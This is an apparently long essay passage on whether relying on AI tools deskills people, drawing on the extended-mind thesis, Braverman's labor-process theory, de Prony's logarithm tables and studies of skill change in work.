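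Osano's distinction between bounded and unbounded checks helps show when this matters. A bounded check is a cheap, local test that doesn't require redoing the work. For example, an *eigenvector* of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its *eigenvalue* is the factor by which it is scaled. Suppose an AI model gives (1, −1) as an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), with eigenvalue 3. A student can check this by multiplying the matrix by the vector. The first entry is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, and the second is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1. The product equals the original vector, so the eigenvalue is 1, not 3. The student can do this check without knowing how to find eigenvectors.

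Osano's example of an unbounded check is about how many fish people can safely take from a lake each year. In a standard model, a fish population *P* changes at the rate

*rP*(1 − *P*/*K*) − *H*

where *r* is the growth rate, *K* is the largest population the lake can support and *H* is the yearly catch. The largest sustainable catch is *rK*/4. If *r* is 0.4 and *K* is 10,000 tonnes, that comes to 1,000 tonnes a year, and an AI model might confidently recommend it. The arithmetic is correct. But at exactly that catch, the population has no margin for a bad year. If *r* is really 0.36, the limit is 900 tonnes, and a catch of 1,000 will eventually wipe out the fish. Substituting numbers back into the equation won't reveal the danger. The user has to ask how good the estimates are and whether this is the right model at all, which takes about as much understanding as doing the work.

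From this Osano derives the rule that students should delegate only what they can independently verify. This is stricter than the three conditions, which allow a person to rely on someone else's competence. The rule makes sense for students who are supposed to be learning the subject, but if it applied to everyone, most people could not use a satellite map. Osano also acknowledges that nobody has proved that students must learn the basics by hand before they can judge AI output. If AI tutoring can build the same understanding, students might not need to learn by hand first.

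Voinea and colleagues start from a tool's *affordances*, which are what it makes possible and what it tempts people to do. A spellchecker lets writers correct their spelling, but it may also lead them to pay less attention to it. A calculator does only the middle step of a task, so students still have to frame the problem and interpret the answer, or get another person to do it. A language model makes it easy to hand over all three steps. Its polished answers also look finished, unlike a bare number that still needs interpreting, and they can be misleading even when the prompt is well written.

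These are mostly reasons to expect the three conditions to fail. Polished answers make errors harder to detect, and handing over every step leaves users with less practice to fall back on. The argument is less convincing where Voinea and colleagues contrast probabilistic language models with deterministic calculators, because a flawed deterministic tool gives the same wrong answer every time. The more important difference is that engineers have thoroughly tested the calculator's methods, as Voinea and colleagues also point out. They want schools to teach habits such as patience and intellectual humility, and developers to offer study modes that give hints and hold back the full answer. In effect, they are trying to meet the detection condition by changing the user and the interface, not by having students avoid language models.

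Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) suggest a different set of conditions in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Losing speed at mental arithmetic matters less, they suggest, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm. They argue that language models put connected abilities such as writing, judgment and critical reasoning at risk together, and aren't yet reliable across all of these. Better models will weaken the point about reliability but not the one about breadth. Someone who loses critical reasoning, unlike someone who loses mental arithmetic, may have trouble evaluating anything, including the tool.

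*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a proposal for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, is the most distinctive rival. On this view, the important question is which skill people lose, however good the tool is. Letting a robot clean the floor or a calculator do the sums seems harmless, but asking a language model whom to date does not. The paper proposes protecting the skills that make up individual or collective autonomy: the ability to make informed decisions about one's own life, the skills a community needs for democratic decision-making, and capacities that AI can't simulate, such as moral cognition.

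One of its four arguments is that an electromagnetic pulse could disable electronic devices over a wide area, which sounds like a reason to keep fallback competence. Another is based on the value of autonomy and would apply even if the tool never failed. Suppose a verified model chose better partners for people than they chose for themselves, and matchmakers stood ready in case it broke down. The three conditions would permit people to lose the ability to choose a partner, but the fundamental-skills approach would not. The fundamental-skills approach is probably right about that case. It gives less guidance for most research skills, because it is hard to say whether, for example, the ability to check a statistical analysis is part of anyone's autonomy.

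### Whether the conditions are too strict

One objection is that people often rely on things nobody has formally verified. Programmers use compilers without proof that they are correct, and patients follow their doctors' advice even though human experts don't come with a specification. If a tool had to satisfy all three conditions completely, we would have to give up much that works.

Users don't have to verify a tool themselves. A shopper can trust a calculator because its makers tested it. A long record of good service is also some evidence that a tool is reliable, but only if people would have noticed any failures. The Royal Majesty's crew didn't complain about the ship's navigation system before it ran onto a shoal, because they hadn't noticed that the system had failed.

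The conditions come in degrees, and how fully a tool must meet them depends on what is at stake. In aviation, for example, engineers have to qualify a software tool only if they use it to skip, reduce or automate a required process without verifying its output, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020). Compilers usually need no qualification, because engineers test the compiled software. Qualification has five levels, and the level a tool needs depends on how engineers use it and how critical the aircraft software is, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

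A tool at the highest level, such as a program that generates code from diagrams for the most critical aircraft software when nobody reviews the code against the diagrams, has to meet 76 objectives. Most tools fall into the lowest level, which has 14. These tools could miss an error but can't introduce one, and engineers can use them without any evidence about how their makers developed them.

Fallback competence comes in degrees too. The Naval Academy's revived teaching was three hours of "celestial familiarization" within a larger navigation course, and Ocean Navigator notes that it omitted the core work with a sextant. An officer with three hours of theory probably couldn't navigate a ship home by the stars. But the Navy had resumed training its ships' navigators in 2011, so the Academy course didn't have to be the whole fallback.

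People can misuse this reply to declare almost any tool good enough. Aviation guards against that with published levels and written requirements that engineers can test software against. It also qualifies each tool for a specific airborne system, so a tool that is acceptable for one job isn't automatically acceptable for another. People rarely assess a general-purpose AI model this way. The same person may use it to plan a birthday party in the morning and check a drug dose in the afternoon, without anyone asking in between whether the stakes have changed.

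## Tools as part of the mind that uses them

Under the three conditions, a person and a tool are separate, so the person loses any skill that passes to the tool. Some philosophers instead think that a tool can become part of its user's mind, and that a skill that moves into such a tool still belongs to the user.

### Inga, Otto and the notebook

The best-known version of this idea comes from *The Extended Mind*, by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998). They begin with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 300. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most of us would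 count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and they see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

Clark and Chalmers write, "Cognitive processes ain't (all) in the head!" Under the *parity principle*, if something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking inside it, then it is part of the thinking.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and goes there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook guides his actions as memory guides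 hers. They also imagine a Twin Otto, physically identical to Otto from the skin inward, who wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there instead. The two men have identical brains but different beliefs, so the belief can't be in the brain alone.

Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's:

1. It is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
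2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

They think the first three are crucial. They are less sure of the fourth, because people may acquire beliefs they never consciously accepted.

### Where the skill goes

Clark and Chalmers recall the old image of an engineer with a slide rule hanging from his belt, and ask what would follow if people always carried a calculator. They answer that a calculator available whenever it is needed is part of the basic equipment with which people think. They don't discuss deskilling, but their view implies that someone who gives up long multiplication for such a calculator has moved the skill rather than lost it, and can still multiply in the same sense that Otto still knows the address.

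This would give Appiah a philosophical reason for his complaint about testing people without their tools. Clark and Chalmers say that taking away the external part lowers a person's competence just as removing part of the brain would, so testing doctors without their AI system would mean testing injured doctors. But the thesis doesn't remove the worry about depending on a tool. If the tool is part of the doctor, a power cut injures the doctor, and the thesis gives no reason to expect fewer power cuts.

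It is also unclear how far counting tools as part of the mind should change what we say about people. In a thought experiment by Aizawa, recounted in a review of *Extended Epistemology*, two students score 92 on an exam, but one of them, Otis, admits to using notecards. He says the cards meet Clark and Chalmers' conditions, so they are no different from the calculators that all students were allowed to use. The professor fails him anyway. A defender of the extended mind can say that the exam was meant to show what Otis could do without the cards, even if they were part of his mind. That seems right, but it requires accepting that we sometimes have good reason to care what a person can do alone, probably including when we train scientists.

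According to the thesis, a tool can be part of a mind whether or not its user could do the task without it. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, imagine that Inga also uses a notebook, although she could remember the address, and they see no reason to treat her notebook differently from Otto's. Similarly, people who work out 777 × 999 on paper are thinking partly on paper, even if they could do it in their heads. The thesis therefore can't be used to decide whether people should keep the unaided skill.

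A newcomer's skill hasn't "moved" to the tool, because the newcomer never had it. According to *The extended hollowed mind*, handing over a procedure or a look-up is often a rational trade, but students who hand over synthesis, argument and evaluation can skip the effort that would have taught them those skills.

### An AI assistant in place of the notebook

Suppose a researcher uses a language model every day to search the literature, do calculations and draft proofs. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts" as part of anyone's mind, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Such people are no longer unusual, so each condition for counting a tool as part of the mind needs to be reconsidered.

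Availability was tested in 2026, when Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, after a US export-control order of June 12 (The Express Tribune, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). Fable 5 was the version open to the public, and the Brennan Center (2026) described the order as a chaotic ban on foreigners using it. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and access began to return on July 1. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the withdrawal of a model already in use for disrupting customers everywhere.

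An interruption of 19 days doesn't automatically disqualify a tool. Clark and Chalmers require only that the information be available in most situations where the person needs it. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, and Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep. A model that was missing for 19 days in a year would be available about 95 percent of the time, more than Inga's memory is. But Inga rarely needs the museum's address while she is asleep, whereas the order applied regardless of what anyone was working on.

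Researchers could presumably switch to an older model or another company's. That makes the interruption less serious, but it also weakens the comparison with Otto, who couldn't have replaced his notebook with a stranger's. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. It would be strange to describe the June order that way, perhaps because the models were too new for anyone to have built their thinking around them.

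The second condition, easy access, looks simple, since anyone can type a question. But it also matters who starts the look-up. Smart and colleagues built Digital Andy, a language model that answers questions with the help of a database of 58 of Clark's publications. Otto opens his own notebook, whereas a separate app searches the database and passes what it finds to the model. They concluded that Digital Andy probably wasn't an extended system, because the model could just as well be part of the app's process as the other way round. (The authors didn't all agree on how much this matters.)

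A researcher who asks a model a question is in Otto's position. The case is less clear when an AI agent works alone for a day and then stops for the researcher to approve one step. By the same reasoning, the researcher might be part of the agent's process. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, describe a milder form of this shift, in which a chatbot produces a whole text from a short request.

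An AI assistant clearly fails the fourth condition, past endorsement, because its answer is often a text that nobody has seen before, whereas Otto wrote what is in his notebook. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for creative work that falls between what a person directs from within and what an external process contributes. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook. Updating an assistant's model is more like replacing the whole notebook overnight with one that mostly agrees with the old one.

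This failure matters less than it seems to, because a pocket calculator also fails the test of past endorsement. Nobody who uses one to multiply 336 by 6290 has already endorsed the answer, 2,113,440. The philosopher Gertler divides Clark and Chalmers' argument into a part about processes and a more contentious part about particular beliefs, and past endorsement belongs to the second. An AI assistant is a poor memory by this standard, but it could still be part of how a researcher thinks, as the Tetris button is part of how a player thinks.

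### The trust that a scientist should withhold

The third condition, automatic endorsement, causes the most trouble. Otto trusts his notebook without question. According to *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Clark once argued that even constant access to Google doesn't extend the mind, because people evaluate what they find there critically. A careful scientist should evaluate an AI assistant's answers just as critically. In March 2023, Heersmink or one of his co-authors asked ChatGPT when the Mona Lisa was painted, and it answered 1802, while Google gave 1503. Models have improved enormously since then, but Claude's draft for Schwartz shows that a newer model's errors can be much harder to spot than a wrong date.

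So the researcher seems to face a choice between accepting the assistant's answers automatically, which makes the assistant part of the researcher's mind but lets errors through, and checking them, which catches errors but makes the assistant an external tool again.

Clark (2015), in *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, sets out this problem as a dilemma. His target is the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, who argues that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it comes from the believer's own cognitive ability. Pritchard's example is Temp, who reads the temperature from a broken thermometer. A hidden helper keeps heating or cooling the room to match the reading, so Temp is always right, but he doesn't know the temperature, because his own ability plays no part in his success.

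Pritchard thought Otto did better than Temp because Otto realized his memory was failing and deliberately took up the notebook to make up for it, so his success is partly to his own credit. Clark replied that this is the wrong picture of an extended mind. People don't usually monitor their own memory as if it were a device, and the more Otto monitors the notebook, the less it resembles a memory. So it seems we can have "knowing Otto or extended Otto, but not both."

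Clark replies that the checking doesn't have to be conscious. He relies on *predictive processing*, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and estimates how reliable each source currently is. On a foggy day, for example, it gives less weight to vision. Suppose Temp's helper takes Wednesdays off. Temp's brain might come to associate Wednesdays with bad readings, so that he ignores the thermometer on those days without noticing that he does. He would be careful without reflecting on it. Otto's brain could weigh the notebook in the same way.

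This probably resolves the dilemma for Otto, if the theory of the brain is correct. It is less convincing for a researcher with an AI assistant. Temp's brain can learn only because bad readings have consequences, and a researcher working on an open question may wait years for any. Temp's brain also needs a cue, in this case Wednesday, but the researcher may not have one, since a flawed proof can look just like a sound one. Clark says Temp's brain would slowly adjust if the helper switched to Tuesdays. However, a new version of a model could arrive before the researcher's brain had adjusted to the last one. The theory doesn't guarantee that people will catch a tool's errors, and experiments are needed to measure how often they do.

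People also have to acquire the unconscious alarm somehow. Schwartz's suspicion of that logarithmic term is probably an example of what Clark describes, and he acquired it by working out similar terms by hand. If that is typical, Clark's solution works best for people who have kept some of the skill the tool was supposed to replace.

Clark's own example of conscious checking has the same feature. A person whose calculator shows a number far from their rough estimate may ask whether the device is faulty or they mistyped. Clark values such reflection but calls it "icing on the cake" as far as having a mind is concerned, though it is a large part of a scientist's job.

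### Degrees of integration and habits of checking

Another response is to ask how closely a tool is integrated with its user, rather than whether it is inside or outside the mind. Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, proposes eight dimensions of this integration, including how information flows between person and tool, how reliable the tool is, how much the user trusts it, how easy it is to use and how far it is tailored to that user. Heersmink (2016), in *The cognitive integration of scientific instruments*, applies the same approach to laboratory equipment.

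Treating trust and reliability as separate dimensions makes it easy to describe a tool that people trust more than they should. Heersmink and colleagues think chatbots are prone to this because their smooth conversation and human-sounding replies can lead users to trust them without good reason, while their training data and inner workings remain hidden. Ideally, users would trust a model as much as it deserves. For example, a researcher might accept a model's reformatting of a bibliography at a glance but check its proofs line by line. The model would then be more closely integrated with the researcher for the first task than for the second.

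Researchers can also learn habits of checking from others instead of having to invent their own. Clark cites Pritchard's later view that education should teach students to test their beliefs and sources, so that they cope better when conditions change. Clark connects this view to what the philosopher Kim Sterelny calls "incremental downstream epistemic engineering," in which communities gradually develop practices that help them understand the world, and pass them on. Science has many of these practices, such as repeating an experiment in another laboratory, and they work even if an individual researcher is too trusting.

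Tools can also help keep their users vigilant. Clark describes airport scanners that occasionally show a false image of a suspicious object to keep a bored operator alert. An AI assistant could plant known errors for the same reason. Users would then have to think about whether to believe it, which by Clark's account makes it harder for the assistant to become part of their minds, at least for a while. He says designers face a "delicate balancing act" between caution and fluent use.

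### Part of the mind and still wrong

A tool could pass all four tests and still be wrong. Twin Otto's notebook is as much a part of his mind as Otto's is of his, but it lists the wrong street. This is no flaw in Clark and Chalmers' account, since people often misremember things even though ordinary memories are in the head. Their conditions are for deciding when a tool counts as part of a thinker, not whether it is reliable. A printed log table that someone consults once in a library can be correct in every entry without being part of anybody's mind.

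The officers of the Royal Majesty had their GPS position in front of them throughout the voyage, could read it easily and accepted it without question. The receiver therefore met the first three conditions, and there is a good case for counting it as part of how the officers kept track of where they were, even though they were 17 miles off course.

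## Deskilling and control of work

Otto chose to carry his notebook, but at work the employer often chooses the tools, and may buy a machine because it lets less skilled people do the job for lower pay. Even if the machine is perfectly reliable, the people who used to do the job have lost something.

The best-known account of how deskilling helps employers control work is Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman, a Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith and worked in steel plants, started from the idea that an employer buys a worker's time and then has to control how the worker spends it. He argued that employers do this partly by breaking up skilled jobs, because workers who know less are cheaper and easier to direct. His book gave rise to the research tradition known as *labor-process theory*.

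### Taylor's machine shop

Braverman built his case on the writings of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management" in the late nineteenth century. He thought Taylor had stated openly what other managers did without saying so, and he found three principles in Taylor's work:

1. Managers gather the knowledge that workers have built up and turn it into rules, so that the work no longer depends on the workers' skill.
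2. Managers take over the thinking. Braverman calls this the separation of *conception*, which is deciding what to do and how, from *execution*, which is doing it.
3. Managers use their monopoly of knowledge to plan each step in advance, including how long the worker may take over it.

Taylor applied these principles to the lathe. A machinist had to weigh the hardness of the metal, the depth of the cut, the speed of the machine and much else, and usually did so from experience. Taylor worked with twelve such variables, and over 26 years he ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests and cut up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination of settings, and his machinists then had to follow instructions based on it.

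An engineer's own slide rule helped him or her think, while Taylor's slide rule moved decisions from the machinist to the planning office. Testing the accuracy of the two instruments would not reveal this difference.

When a congressional committee asked why workers shouldn't study their own work, Taylor said many were clever enough but had neither the time nor the money. Braverman replies that this only shows who can afford to study the work. Taylor had also written that his system would reach its full potential only when nearly all the machines were run by men "of smaller calibre and attainments," who would cost less.

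Critics have accused Braverman of nostalgia for craft work, according to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025), although he had answered that charge in his introduction. He did not object to efficient methods as such. In one example, a tinsmith who needs a single funnel draws the pattern, cuts the metal, rolls it and solders the seams. For a large order, the tinsmith does all the cutting first, then all the rolling, which saves a good deal of time, and still knows how to make a funnel. Braverman thought the damage begins when an employer permanently assigns each step to a different person.

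### Buying each part of a job at its own price

Adam Smith explained in 1776 that dividing up work makes it more productive because people get faster with practice, waste no time switching between tasks, and invent machines for the simpler steps. In 1832 the mathematician Charles Babbage added a reason he considered more important. An employer who splits up a job can pay for exactly the skill each step requires. Someone who does the whole job must be good enough for the hardest step, and the employer pays for that skill even during the easy ones. Braverman calls this the *Babbage principle*.

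Babbage calculated how much the division of labor saved in making pins. A pound of pins, or about 5,500, took roughly 7.7 hours of labor and cost 12.9 pence in wages. The man who coated the pins with tin earned 72 pence a day, but more than half of the total time went into fixing the heads, which women did for 15 pence a day. If the tinner had done every step at the same speed as the specialists, the labor would have cost about 46 pence. Dividing the work therefore saved more than 33 pence a pound through lower wages alone.

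Babbage treated these wages as a measure of skill, which is doubtful, since employers paid women and children less for most work. But the manufacturer saved money whatever the reason for the low wages. Braverman concludes that employers will tend to divide work until a few people's time is extremely valuable and most people's is worth almost nothing.

### Making logarithms like pins

The same principle produced one of the largest sets of logarithm tables ever calculated. In 1793 the French revolutionary government asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony for new tables, partly because it wanted to divide the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90 degrees. The logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 200,000 were only part of the job. De Prony worked out that even with three or four able colleagues he wouldn't live long enough to finish.

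As he told the story, he then came across Smith's book in a shop, opened it at the chapter on pin-making, and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way. De Prony, in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, adds that his teaching at the École Polytechnique had prepared him for the idea. That school didn't exist yet in 1793, so he may have improved the story over the years. The organization itself is clear enough:

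| Section | Who was in it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| First | Four or five leading mathematicians | Chose the formulas and worked out some fundamental numbers |
| Second | Seven or eight people with advanced mathematics | Turned the formulas into starting values, prepared the worksheets and checked the results |
| Third | Dozens of "computers," then a word for people who calculate | Added and subtracted |

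In 1801, de Prony said that the third section had 60 to 80 people, but decades later he gave the number as 150 to 200. The surviving pay lists suggest that only 20 or 25 worked there at any one time. Nine-tenths of the section's workers reportedly knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction.

They could still produce logarithms because of the *method of differences*. The squares of 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, are 1, 4, 9 and 16. The gaps between them are 3, 5 and 7, each 2 larger than the one before. Anybody who knows this can continue the table using only addition. The next gap is 7 + 2 = 9, so the square of 5 is 16 + 9 = 25.

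Logarithms don't follow this pattern exactly, but they come close over a short range. To six decimal places, the logarithms of 201, 202 and 203 are 2.303196, 2.305351 and 2.307496. The gaps between them are 0.002155 and 0.002145, a decrease of 0.000010. If the next gap shrinks by the same amount, it will be 0.002135, which gives 2.309631 for the logarithm of 204. The correct figure is 2.309630. Such errors build up, so the real calculations used more decimal places and more levels of differences, and the second section supplied new starting values at intervals.

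The computers finished around 1796. Those who knew the least mathematics usually made the fewest mistakes. Two groups did all the calculations separately so that each could check the other, and the second section could test the results without repeating the calculations. This arrangement was very safe by the three conditions because the results were checked, errors were likely to be noticed, and the upper sections could have done the work themselves.

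It was less obviously good for the third section. Its members could spend three years producing logarithms without learning what a logarithm was. One of them, Louis Saget, claimed to calculate 200 a day and complained in 1795 that he earned 2,600 francs a year while the other computers earned 3,400. De Prony, whose own salary was 12,000 a few months later, raised Saget's to 3,000.

But the project didn't deskill Saget and his colleagues, because they had never been mathematicians. A few were reportedly hairdressers whom the Revolution had put out of work. Dividing up the work also seems to have made the best use of scarce skills, since a handful of mathematicians couldn't have produced the tables alone. Braverman dismisses that general defense of dividing up work as mostly false.

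The project shows how completely conception and execution can be separated. Babbage expected that a calculating engine would one day replace the entire third section. The historian Daston describes how human work reduced to a mechanical level suggested the idea of machine intelligence.

This partly supports the calculator objection. The pocket calculator took over the kind of work de Prony gave his third section, after other people had already done the thinking. An AI model that picks the formula, plans the calculation and checks the answer does the work of the second section and some of the first. Someone can therefore accept that replacing the human computers was harmless without accepting that replacing the people who planned and checked their work would be harmless too.

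### Whether work as a whole lost skill

Braverman's critics replied that work in general doesn't seem to have become less skilled. The optimistic view was already popular when he wrote. Gallie (2012), in *Skills, Job Control and the Quality of Work*, describes how the economist Clark Kerr and his colleagues expected more sophisticated technology to bring *upskilling*, a rise in the skill that work demands. They also expected employees to gain a greater say over their jobs.

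Evidence from the next decade fitted neither side very well. Spenner (1983), in *Deciphering Prometheus*, found that studies of the whole workforce showed little net change in skill in the preceding years, while case studies of particular kinds of work showed larger changes in both directions. Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, drew on his own and others' research to criticize the deskilling thesis on theoretical, empirical and methodological grounds. *New Technology, Job Content, and Worker Alienation*, an American study of the communications industry, found upgrading between 1950 and 1980, followed by the beginning of a deskilling trend.

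Braverman's deskilling thesis fits an earlier period better. *Human capital formation from occupations* classifies the job titles of more than 30,000 English male workers between 1550 and 1850. The share of unskilled workers rose from 20 percent in the late sixteenth century to nearly 40 percent in the early nineteenth, while the share of semi-skilled manual workers accounted for most of the offsetting decline. The share of highly skilled workmen, including those who built and ran the new machines, rose modestly over the same period.

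Part of the disagreement comes from what people measure. Suppose a laboratory has five technicians, whose jobs rate 6 for skill, and five assistants, whose jobs rate 2. A new machine simplifies the technicians' jobs, which now rate 5, and replaces the assistants, who find similar work elsewhere. The average rating of jobs in the laboratory rises from 4 to 5, even though the average for the same ten workers falls from 4 to 3.5.

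| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A technician's job | 6 | 5 |
| Average job in the laboratory | 4 | 5 |
| Average job of the same ten people | 4 | 3.5 |

The technicians' complaint of deskilling and the laboratory's report of upskilling could both be true. Following individual workers might give another answer, since one technician might retrain as an engineer and another might leave the field. Some people could therefore suffer large losses even when a study finds little change in the average. Such a finding does count against Braverman's stronger claim that the mass of workers were losing skill, because losses on that scale would probably show up in the average unless something else offset them.

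Braverman anticipated the argument that work has become more skilled on average. He compared it to a statistician's claim to be comfortable on average "with one foot in the fire and the other in ice water." He also distrusted the job categories used to measure skill. In the 1930s Alba Edwards, an official at the US Census Bureau, separated machine operators from other laborers, and the operators came to count as "semiskilled." A truck driver then ranked above a man who drove a team of horses, although handling horses probably took longer to learn. Many farm laborers could plow, look after animals and repair buildings, yet sociologists took their decline from 17.7 to 1.7 percent of the workforce between 1900 and 1970 as a move to more skilled work.

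This is a good reason to distrust job titles, but it applies to evidence on both sides, including the English figures. Braverman's judgments weren't always reliable either. He thought most programmers had already become coders who translated other people's plans into instructions, a job they could learn in a few months, but programming remained skilled and well paid for decades afterward.

### Gains at the top, losses in the middle

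A third possibility is *polarization*, in which skilled and unskilled work both grow, or some workers gain skill while others do not. Gallie (1991), in *Patterns of Skill Change*, tested upskilling, deskilling and polarization against new British survey data, when representative evidence was scarce. The strongest general trend was a marked rise in the skill jobs required, which counts against Braverman's deskilling thesis. But people who already had skilled jobs gained the most, so the gap between them and other workers widened.

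In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided work into tasks and asked which ones a computer could do by following explicit rules. Computers replaced people in these routine tasks, such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly, and made people more productive at non-routine ones, such as solving new problems or managing others. Their model accounted for 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand toward college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Nearly half of that effect came from changes within individual occupations. Later researchers pointed out that routine tasks were most common in middle-wage jobs, so automating them would tend to reduce the share of those jobs.

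On this account, a professional could feel fairly safe because nobody knew how to write down the rules for designing a study or drafting a legal argument. Language models weaken that protection because they learn from examples and can draft the argument without a programmer having written the rules. The distinction between routine and non-routine work may still describe the past well, but it's a poor guide to which research tasks people will keep doing.

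A machine can also create skilled work for the people it seems to displace. Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes paper mills where operators used to judge the pulp by touch and smell. After computerization, they sat in control rooms and watched numbers on screens. They lost one skill, but the new system also produced data about the process, and operators who learned to interpret the data could understand the mill better than before. Zuboff called this effect *informating*. Whether operators benefited depended on managers, who could share the data and let operators act on it, or keep control of it and use it to monitor them.

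### Who bears the loss and who owns the tool

The calculator objection holds that we lost nothing we still needed, but in a workplace that depends on who "we" are. When electronic machines replaced human computers, the public got cheaper and more accurate calculations, while the human computers had to find other work. Such a change could meet all three conditions even if it left every displaced worker worse off for life.

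Such changes aren't necessarily wrong, since customers gain from cheap pins and a society that kept every job as it was would be poor. But anyone who calls a loss of skill harmless should be able to say what happened to the people who had the skill, and whether they shared in the gain. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that people with little training can now do some skilled work with AI, which drives down wages. This is another case of the Babbage principle, although it may also be an opportunity for newcomers who couldn't have got the job before.

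AI tools differ from calculators more in ownership than in reliability. Someone who bought a log table or a pocket calculator could keep using it for decades without permission from the publisher or manufacturer. Most researchers use the leading AI models as a service. The company decides what the model costs, when a new version replaces it and which requests it will refuse. Governments can also intervene, as the 19-day withdrawal of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed. If a downloadable model is good enough for their purpose and they can afford the hardware, researchers can run it themselves and have much the same control over it as an engineer had over a slide rule.

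There is also a parallel between Taylor's first principle and the way AI companies train models on an enormous amount of written work, including scientific papers and code, and sell access to the result. The parallel is imperfect, because researchers publish their findings for others to use, whereas Taylor's machinists had reasons to keep their methods to themselves. Training a model on a proof also doesn't make anyone forget how to prove the theorem. The parallel becomes closer if universities use the model as a reason to employ fewer people who can prove theorems.

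### Who keeps the conception of a study

A research project involves choosing a question, deciding what would count as an answer, doing the work and interpreting the results. Scientists who give an AI model some of these steps may resemble Braverman's tinsmith, who divides up the work but still understands all of it. Schwartz was in roughly this position when he supervised Claude. He chose the problem and knew enough to reject a bad answer, so he kept the conception of the study while the model did much of the execution.

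Software can also take over some of the thinking and leave its user to assemble the results. In a 2025 survey by Hank Lee of Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, described in Communications of the ACM, knowledge workers reported that generative AI made their tasks feel easier. The researchers found that these workers were ceding problem-solving to the system and concentrating on gathering and integrating its responses. Taylor moved the thinking from the worker to the manager, while here some of it moves to the software. The survey relies on self-reports, so it can't show how good the workers' thinking was, but it suggests that people don't automatically keep the interesting part of the work.

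Whether losing a skill to a tool matters depends on the person's authority as well as their skill. A professor who doesn't like a model's plan can drop it. An assistant who checks 50 AI-written summaries a day may have no power to change the question they address, and too little time to find out whether it is sensible. A survey that counted AI users would put both people in the same category.

Trainees have the most to lose, because students and junior staff have traditionally learned by doing much of the routine work of research, such as searching the literature, cleaning data and running standard calculations. How far competence depends on such apprenticeships is a separate question. Matt Beane of the University of California at Santa Barbara, who fears a loss of future expertise, told Communications of the ACM that senior engineers and coders can often work faster and better with AI, but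 that it can harm younger workers, who benefit from collaborating with experts.

A laboratory might let this happen even if it values training. Suppose a trainee costs $40,000 a year and does routine work that would cost $30,000 to buy elsewhere, so the net cost of training is $10,000. If an AI model can do the same work for $2,000, the net cost rises to $38,000, although the trainee is no worse than before. The laboratory saves money by hiring fewer trainees, but other laboratories will bear much of the loss ten years later, when they look for experienced scientists.

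Routine work isn't always good training. De Prony's human computers did a great deal of it and had no obvious way to move up to the second section. Braverman reports that keypunch operators, who typed data onto cards for early computers, tended to stay in that job, while office messengers could become file clerks and then typists. A student who spends a year reformatting references for a supervisor may learn very little, and giving that work to a machine could benefit the student.

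### The case for reskilling

People who favor *reskilling*, which means learning new skills in place of those lost, have a strong argument here. A trainee who no longer has to do $30,000 worth of routine work could spend that year on something harder. With an AI model to write code and suggest statistical tests, a doctoral student might carry out a whole study that the division of labor once split among the student, a programmer and a statistician.

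Braverman himself wrote that computers reunify work by eliminating many of the small steps that employers had given to separate people, and that they could have done much to undo the detailed division of labor. He blamed capitalism for splitting office work up again. He thought workers could regain control of production only by learning the science and engineering behind it, and that people already spent enough years in school to do so. He didn't want workers to go back to the old crafts.

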